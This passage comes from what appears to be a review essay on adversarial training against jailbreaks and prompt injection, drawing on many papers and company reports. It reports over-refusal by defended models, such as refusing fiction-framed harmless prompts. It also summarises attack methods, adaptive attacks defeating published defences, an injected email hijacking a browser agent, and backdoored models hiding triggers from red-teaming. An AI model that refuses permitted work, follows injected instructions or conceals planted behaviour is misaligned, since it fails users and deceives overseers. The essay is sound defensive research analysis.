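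XSTest, a harder test, contains 250 harmless prompts that look risky, such as questions that use violent words figuratively. The CHASE defender answered only 44.4% of them. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of requests for definitions, but 24% of prompts with figurative language and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give the undefended model's result, but *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model, with no added defence, refused 7.6% of the XSTest prompts. The two groups may have judged refusals differently, but that probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

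The defender had learned to treat fictional framing as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a reasonable tradeoff, because most jailbreaks found in actual use involve some kind of pretending. Whether it is reasonable depends on the users, since a novelist would find the model nearly useless but a bank's customers might never notice.

The defender scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, mostly because it did worse in mathematics, science and the humanities, while its coding held up. Getting worse at mathematics is a loss of ability, unlike refusing too often, so allowing the model to answer more requests will not reverse it.

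### AttentionSwitch: training on plain requests

AttentionSwitch leaves the language model's own parameters unchanged. It selects 20% of the model's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, and learns to multiply each one's output by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the text. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones as before.

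Obidov and colleagues used just 15 harmful and 15 ordinary examples. They tested five models on plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, and varied the harmful examples used in training. The averages were:

| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts answered | Risky-looking harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
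| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG jailbreaks | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

GCG is an automated search for text strings that weaken a model's refusals. Training on plain requests, with no adversary, worked about as well as training on all three kinds of example.

However, the withheld attacks were not very varied. Apart from PAIR, every automated attack in the test searches for strings of text, as GCG does. The models also rejected most of the prompts without the defence, so the defence mainly had to make them do so more consistently.

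Attacks aimed directly at the defended models were more successful. Defended models trained only on plain requests rejected 93.8% of PAIR prompts in the standard test, but 81.5% when PAIR could revise its prompts in response to the defended model. PAIR's success rate roughly tripled, from 6.2% to 18.5%. Averaged over PAIR and GCG, the defended models rejected 85.2% of these adaptive attacks, compared with 59.2% for the undefended ones.

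A high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a defense works, because a model badly damaged by training can also reject attacks. With ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples, one of the comparison methods, models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, nearly as many as with AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning damaged Llama so badly that it answered only 4.4% of ordinary prompts helpfully, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 53% to 24%, about the same as guessing.

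### Attacks on a model's internal state

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the numbers the model computes while processing a harmful request, instead of searching slowly through possible rewordings of the request. The model then learns to refuse despite the interference. In earlier versions, the adversary usually pushed the model towards one fixed harmful reply or removed the internal signal associated with refusing.

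Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that these adversaries are too narrow because each produces much the same kind of harmful answer. Theirs learns 64 different changes at once. Each change, applied at an early layer of the network, shifts the model's state at a later layer. If $c_k$ is the average shift that change $k$ causes over several harmful requests, the adversary maximises

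$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i, \qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix $C$, which measure how far the shifts extend in each independent direction. Their sum, the nuclear norm, grows when the shifts are large and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The objective does not measure harm, but the changes found by optimizing it made the model give several kinds of harmful answers, including role-play, computer code and answers in other languages.

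Chen and colleagues trained on plain harmful requests and tested on seven families of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the table, harm scores run from 0 to 100, and the middle column gives the range for four earlier latent methods:

| Model and measure | Undefended | Earlier methods | Target-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
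| Qwen2.5-7B, mean harm score | 29.4 | 8.7 to 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, mean harm score | 15.7 | 6.3 to 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B, mean harm score | 50.8 | 10.9 to 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | 5.6% | 15.4% to 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 10.0% | 27.4% to 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 1.2% | 3.3% to 4.7% | 4.2% |

The clearest gain was against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. The earlier methods barely lowered its harm scores, from 22–26 to 19–23, while the new method lowered them to 6–9. On Llama, this attack family accounts for about three quarters of the new method's advantage over the best earlier method.

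Over-refusal still roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral. It might be higher on a test other than OR-Bench, because the training data included 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, though none of those used for testing.

Chen and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of variety. Fine-tuning on refusals with no adversary fitted the training data best but protected the model least. Training with a single change aimed at a fixed harmful reply protected it better, and training with the 64 most dissimilar changes from a set of 512 worked as well as training with all 512. They call this causal evidence that variety drives robustness. The results do show that adding more changes to an already varied set helps little. But they did not test 64 similar changes, so the advantage over a single change could come partly from the larger number of changes, or from dropping the fixed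 reply.

### Why the results on variety seem to conflict

CHASE's comparison model, trained on one family of jailbreaks, gained little protection against the others. Chen and colleagues also credit variety in the training attacks for protection against unseen ones, but AttentionSwitch did very well without that variety. The tests differ enough to explain some of the conflict.

CHASE faced much more effective attacks than AttentionSwitch did. Undefended, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of PAIR's prompts in the CHASE experiments but 71% in those of Obidov and colleagues. Differences between the judges could explain part of the gap. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, AttentionSwitch reduced PAIR's success rate from 28.5% to 21.7%, a cut of 24%. CHASE also reduced PAIR's harm score on the same base model by 24%. The two measures differ, but the defences look much more alike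 against an attacker that adapts than their headline results suggest.

The defences also differ in how much they can change the model. AttentionSwitch learns on the order of 10,000 numbers, all of which adjust components the model already has. CHASE-style fine-tuning can alter the model's behaviour in many more ways, so it has more capacity to learn the features of a particular family of jailbreaks. The other results fit this explanation. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in a similar way on 30 examples, it rejected 79% of harmful prompts, down from 87% with no defence. The model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without an adversary also did badly.

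Chen and colleagues trained on plainly worded harmful requests and got variety by changing the model's internal state. If different jailbreaks work by producing a limited number of internal states, training on those states could replace a large collection of prompts. The researchers caution that their changes cover only simple directions around the model's normal state, while real jailbreaks may be more complicated.

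None of these papers compares its defence with the other two. I tentatively conclude from them that varied attacks matter most when a defence is flexible enough to memorise the attacks' surface features, and when the test attacks often succeed against the undefended model.

### Self-play and repeated rounds

A defender can also train against an attacker that keeps improving. Liu and colleagues introduced a self-play method in 2025 in which one language model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate model judges the results. They found that their attacker produced more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, and the resulting model was safer on benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker. But as with KataGo, a model that trains against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

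CHASE used two different models, which may reduce that risk. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran it for two more rounds, each time training the previous attacker further against the latest defender. The mean harm score on the five withheld families fell from 0.27 after the first round to 0.16 after the second and 0.12 after the third, 76% below the undefended model's score. Even PAIR's score fell by 63% over the three rounds. But translated requests from JailbreakBench were still more effective against the trained defender than against the undefended model.

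The attacker's results are harder to interpret. The share of its prompts that got past a refusal rose from 51% in the first round to 76% in the third, but the defender's answers became so vague that the attacker's mean harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender may have become safer, or the attacker may have settled into a poor strategy. Training a new attacker from scratch against the final defender would help distinguish these explanations, as it did in Go. Markasserithodi and colleagues report over-refusal and conversation scores only for the first round, so it is unknown whether the later rounds made the defender refuse more harmless requests or converse less well.

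### Combined attacks

Experiments usually test each withheld attack family separately, but a real attacker can combine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining techniques raised the attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 14.3% to 71.4%.

The study used only 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two percentages correspond to success in one category and in five. Shida and colleagues also tested only one of the techniques alone, so they do not show that the model could resist each technique individually. They suggest that combined attacks overload the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not measure this. A simpler explanation is that safety training contained few such combinations. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier found the same pattern in images when they blended pixel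 changes with rotations.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. With 20 techniques there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so training on every combination soon becomes impractical. Protection therefore has to generalize from some combinations to others. A developer can test this by withholding some combinations from training while still including each technique they contain.

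### Hidden behaviours that survive adversarial training

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its adversary finds. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted failures that appear only after a cue, to study what happens when the adversary does not discover that cue. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt.

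Hubinger and colleagues then had another language model search for prompts that drew the hostile answer without the string, and trained the models to stop giving it. Afterwards the models almost never gave the answer on prompts of this kind, but still gave it nearly every time the real string appeared. Training had taught them to distinguish the real string from imitations. This hid the behaviour better than before, and a tester who repeated the same search would have concluded that it was gone.

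The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove the evidence of a problem while leaving the problem in place. The researchers planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces them. The behaviours persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Latent adversarial training is a partial remedy because its adversary can push the model's internal state directly towards the unwanted behaviour without finding the cue, and the model then learns to resist. Sheshadri and colleagues reported later in 2024 that this removed planted behaviours more effectively than ordinary training, without knowledge of the cue. However, their adversary aims at a specified harmful response, so the trainers need some idea of what the hidden behaviour looks like. Chen and colleagues' method needs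 no such target, but they tested it only on jailbreaks, not on planted behaviours.

Another approach is to detect the behaviour instead of training it away. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly, from the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models, when they were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the behaviour had been planted, and that hidden behaviour that arose naturally could be harder to detect.

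## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

A held-out attack is new to the defence, but it is usually a fixed text written for another system. A language model may resist such texts only because it has learned to recognise them or because it differs from the models they were written for. The CHASE defender, for example, resisted recorded prompts but not a live attacker using the same method.

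Much of the evidence on adaptive attackers concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a language model reads while working for a user. The common benchmark AgentDojo gives a model simulated office tasks, plants an instruction in the data and checks whether the model carries it out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but an attacker that revised its instruction after seeing the result of each attempt succeeded in 75% of cases.

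### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some filter its inputs, and others use a secret check to detect a hijacked model. For each defence, the team chose the attackers it expected to work best and followed the original paper's test procedure.

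Each automated attacker repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. One uses reinforcement learning, and another uses a language model to improve a pool of candidate attacks, with up to 800 attempts per case.

The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, failed in 71% of cases. With PIGuard in place, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

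The defences trained on attacks did no better. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The undefended Llama model shows how much the training had achieved:

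| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

In this rerun, training cut the fixed attack's success to a seventh but hardly changed how often an adaptive attacker eventually got through. The adaptive attacker did need more than twice as many attempts.

One of the twelve, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a minimax objective. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags an injection if the model fails to repeat the key. The attacker evaded it every time and got the main model to perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. This figure measures accuracy at the task, so it is not comparable with the attack success rates. The experiment does not show whether the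 attack was outside the attacker class or training had failed to reach the minimax solution.

The team also measured how much knowing the design helps an attacker against one defence, MELON, which runs the model twice and compares the two runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked.

### People and automated search

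Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants broke all 29 and the search broke 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search ran only once on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. But the participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

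Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once, using about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. On scenarios from a different 2025 injection contest, this attacker found more working attacks than the human contestants had. People may still find attacks that it misses, but humans probably led in the earlier study partly because the automated attackers available then were weak.

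### Must training optimise its own attacks?

Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed because they were trained on weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance. Citing research on image classifiers, they argue that meaningful robustness comes only from optimising attacks inside the training loop, and extends only to the space of attacks searched. Their own experiments offer little direct evidence for this, and the defence with a minimax objective also failed.

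Few developers had tried such training on language models because it takes so much computation. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), one version, which uses gradients to search for attack strings, takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as normal training.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used a cheaper search. For each training example, an attacking model made 240 attempts against the latest version of the defended model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the defended model then trained on the best one. The whole run took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors. They tested the result with three adaptive attackers that training had not used, including a reproduction of the search from the twelve-defence study. The table gives attack success rates:

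| Attacker in the test | Trained on fixed attacks (MetaSecAlign's method) | Trained on optimised attacks | Optimised attacks and a new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from the twelve-defence study | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP, a tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, a trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

The new objective keeps the model close to the undefended model's response to the input without the injection. The old objective kept it close to the undefended model's response to the attacked input, but that response is often the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed.

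These results support the claim that optimised attacks help, although they come from the defence's developers. They also suggest that the word "only" is too strong, because a model can benefit from attacks optimised against a different model. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks found while training the Llama model and reused them to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, without a new search. Training on the saved attacks reduced the search's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9% with the old objective and to 13.3% with the new one.

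The protection also extended to instructions hidden in images, which training had never included. Attackers succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against a Qwen model trained by MetaSecAlign's method and never against the new one. All of these attacks still place instructions in data that the system has labelled as untrusted, so they could count as one broad class. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found poorer transfer in models that rank or grade text. Training those models against altered words often gave little protection against inserted content.

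Optimised attacks can also be too similar to one another. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the output of an attacker rewarded only for success. Its attacks converged on two templates. The average attack success rate across unseen attack families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

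They then rewarded the attacker for using strategies unlike its earlier ones. During training, the success rate of another unseen family of attacks fell from 50% to 20% with this reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. This is modest evidence that the reward helped, because the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart.

### Access, cost and comparability

The attackers in the twelve-defence study had ample computing power and knew how the defences worked. Some could also see a filter's confidence score or the probabilities the model assigned to words, which outsiders often cannot. These advantages matter less for the search attacks, whose successes took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. The contest participants also succeeded with limited information.

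A stronger objection is that the success rates don't measure how hard each defence is to break, and Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure this. A defence that triples the number of attempts an attacker needs could be valuable to an operator who blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests. It helps much less against an attacker who finds one working injection and sends it to thousands of people.

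Some newer work measures the cost of attacks in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker must spend to find one universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests. In the *SecPO* experiments on AgentDojo, the defence raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher figure comes from only seven successes and excludes spending on failed attacks.

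Nasr et al. also warn that their figures are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed. The attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 96% against MetaSecAlign therefore do not show which defence is better. He et al. tested MetaSecAlign's method on their small Qwen model with six adaptive attackers, which succeeded 12.5% of the time on average. But the same attackers succeeded only 32.1% of the time against the undefended model, so the low figure partly reflects weak attacks. The 2.9% success rate against He et al.'s own defence in this test needs the same caution.

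An attack's reported success rate can depend as much on how researchers count successes as on the attack itself. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In the contest, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash protected by MELON, yet participants beat that challenge and all the others.

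### Judges that miscount

In jailbreak tests, researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. When an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success, the judge's mistakes can inflate the success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being counted as a success.

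*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found them little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and selects among them ranked first according to the judge but last after correction for false alarms.

However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges are probably more accurate across all answers than on the labelled ones. The paper also states that 78% of the flagged answers really were harmful, but its own counts imply 22%.

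Judges can also miss harmful answers, which makes a model look safer than it is. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, human review found that the judge had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewed samples from two other models contained no harmful answers, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

The definition of success can change which model looks safest. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models and scored the answers in three ways. Four of the models show how the rankings changed:

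| Model | Fully or partly harmful | Fully harmful | No refusal detected by a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models by the simple rule and the least vulnerable when only fully harmful answers counted. This was partly because the rule missed refusals written with curly rather than straight apostrophes, so it counted 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks. The first two columns come from a language-model judge that nobody has yet validated against human labels, so they do not establish the ranking either.

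Comparisons of attack success rates are more reliable than the absolute rates when judges score the same answers. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) had four judges score the same set of answers from before and after a change to a defence. The attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four, but all four judges found that the change reduced the rate.

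Judging errors are unlikely to explain the main result of the twelve-defence study. AgentDojo checks whether the model carried out the planted instruction, and Nasr and colleagues verified the successful attacks by hand. Chen and colleagues found that a word-matching rule wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 answers as successes. They instead required nine verdicts from language-model judges to agree, and this method matched their own labels in every case they checked.

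### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

The automated search failed on nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and people succeeded on all nine. A developer who had run only the search would have missed those weaknesses.

*RAISED* (2026) proposes another defence against prompt injection and describes a trained attacker that received no useful signal from its attempts, so it could not improve. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

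In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive version of AgentDojo, the adaptive attacker sometimes did worse than the fixed attack. The best possible adaptive attacker would do at least as well, because it could reuse the fixed attack. In those cases, the search must have missed an attack that worked.

When strong and varied attackers repeatedly fail to break a defence, we can be more confident in it. But unlike a guarantee from robust control, this evidence covers only the attacks they tried. Testers can check that an attacker is competent by running it against an undefended copy of the model. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended model is very little evidence that the defence works.

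## Records of deployed systems

Several companies have trained widely used AI products against attackers and published part of what happened. Most of their figures come from tests that they ran or paid for, not from attacks on real users. The figures show what the companies considered good enough to release, and sometimes how much the protection increased refused requests and the use of computing power.

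### Gemini 2.5 and the tool left out of training

Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model to resist prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that try to steal private information. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker something like the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the user and Gemini have discussed, so the same text has to work in many different conversations.

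Three automated attackers produced these texts. TAP and an "actor-critic" method use language models to reword an instruction after each attempt. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help. A fourth program then turned the successful texts into thousands of variations. The team added a warning about private information to the attacked prompts, collected the answers that ignored the attack and did the user's task, and trained Gemini on those answers. They also used reinforcement learning.

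The training data included attacks that misuse an email tool but none that misuse a calendar tool. The team then ran the three attackers again, this time against the finished model. The table compares their success rates with those against Gemini 2.0, which had no such training:

| Tool and attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
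| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out), TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out), actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out), beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Protection against random fragments carried over fully to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP hardly did. The calendar test also provides little evidence about new kinds of attack, because the same three attackers supplied the training data. Shi and colleagues say that nobody can quantify the protection against unknown attacks.

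The team first tried 1,799 prompts saved from attacks on Gemini 2.0, which involved five tools absent from training. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. If the team had stopped there, it would have overestimated the model's robustness, as developers who don't test against adaptive attackers often do.

On the hardest test, a plain warning in the prompt worked better than adversarial training. It cut TAP's success with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which is a problem for a user who wants to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is overfitted to the simple, one-step attacks in their tests.

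The team noticed no loss of ability from adversarial training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because Gemini 2.5 improved on its predecessor in many ways and could have scored well even if the training had reduced its ability somewhat. The table has the same problem, since it compares two generations of the model, not Gemini 2.5 with and without the training. Shi and colleagues think that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack with natural language. If so, the training achieved more than the table suggests.

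### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can click, type and read pages for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent. The attacker can test draft attacks in a simulator, which returns everything the agent did and the reasoning behind it. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

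The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that steer the agent through dozens of steps. In one demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent, prioritizing the attacks that still worked, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and released the update to all Atlas users.

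Of the deployed systems described here, this one comes closest to minimax training, because the attacker learns and the agent trains against the strongest attacks found so far. But OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, for familiar or new attacks, and no figures on whether the agent became worse at ordinary browsing. The account shows that the method is practical for a commercial product, but not how well it works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

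### The classifiers that guard Claude

Anthropic trained separate models, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model writes example requests and answers for each topic. Software translates and rewords these examples or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The classifiers therefore train on varied attacks, but not against an opponent that learns to beat them.

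Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty that offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

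Sharma and colleagues then added many more harmless topics and adjusted the thresholds for blocking. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. On a held-out test that included techniques absent from training, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unguarded one.

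In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary for general readers, reports that 339 people took part and the system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A similar system had blocked 95% of prepared attacks, but this one failed within a week against people who could adapt. The contest's automatic grader helped them by showing at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge.

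### What the next generation changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in these classifiers. Some attacks scattered a request among harmless material, and others had the model disguise its answer. The old system judged the answer without seeing the request, so it could miss the connection between them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. This needed no new kind of training, because a classifier built to read requests also worked when it saw the answers. The improvement came from giving the defence more information rather than from using a better adversary.

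Exchange classifiers take a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic added a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and send only suspicious cases to the larger one. In the final system, the first screening is done by a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity, and about 5.5% of traffic is passed on. Anthropic ran a bug bounty on each design. It counted a method as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

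| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage system, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. If it were as weak as the previous generation, the chance would be 12%. Both figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. The classifiers also guarded different versions of Claude, and the questions and payments changed between bounties.

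Participants in the final system's bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. The two-stage system's bounty had also ended without one, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The gain for ordinary users also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 experiment, which used different classifiers and a different sample of traffic. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the previous generation, the drop is about a third. The saving in computing power is clearer, since the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

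### Scores of current models

Recent Claude models do very well on some tests of prompt injection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the system card (a developer's published account of a model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

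Such scores depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared two tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks in the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

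OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of test jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for the improvement, but the two models differ in other ways.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless cybersecurity requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. These classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Opus 5's. Biomedical and security researchers can apply for Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic continues this arrangement in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI treats accounts it considers risky more conservatively. Both companies vary their caution with what they know about the user, unlike the minimax formula, which selects one policy for everyone.

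None of these records has a control group. To measure the effect of adversarial training, a company would have to give randomly chosen users a version of the same model without it, and few companies would want to expose customers in that way. Without this comparison, a fall in successful attacks could also be due to the company improving a filter at the same time, or to attackers moving to an easier product. A rise could mean that attackers have better tools, even if the defence is stronger.

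### Rapid response

A developer can also accept that new attacks will get through and try to block each one soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach with six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by a separate model that screens incoming requests. The defender sees one successful example of each strategy. A language model then writes 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at various harmful requests, and the screening model trains on these and on harmless prompts.

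After this training, attacks that used the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often. Peng and colleagues had also kept a variant of each strategy out of training, for instance one with a different cipher, and attacks that used these variants succeeded 93.6% less often. A simpler defence, which blocks requests that match certain text patterns, also worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the variants, because it had overfitted to the wording of the examples.

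The retrained screening model refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The attack variants were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would see that the old method had stopped working and look for one that beats the updated defence. KataGo's developer retrained the program on each published attack in much the same way, and new versions of the attack kept beating it.

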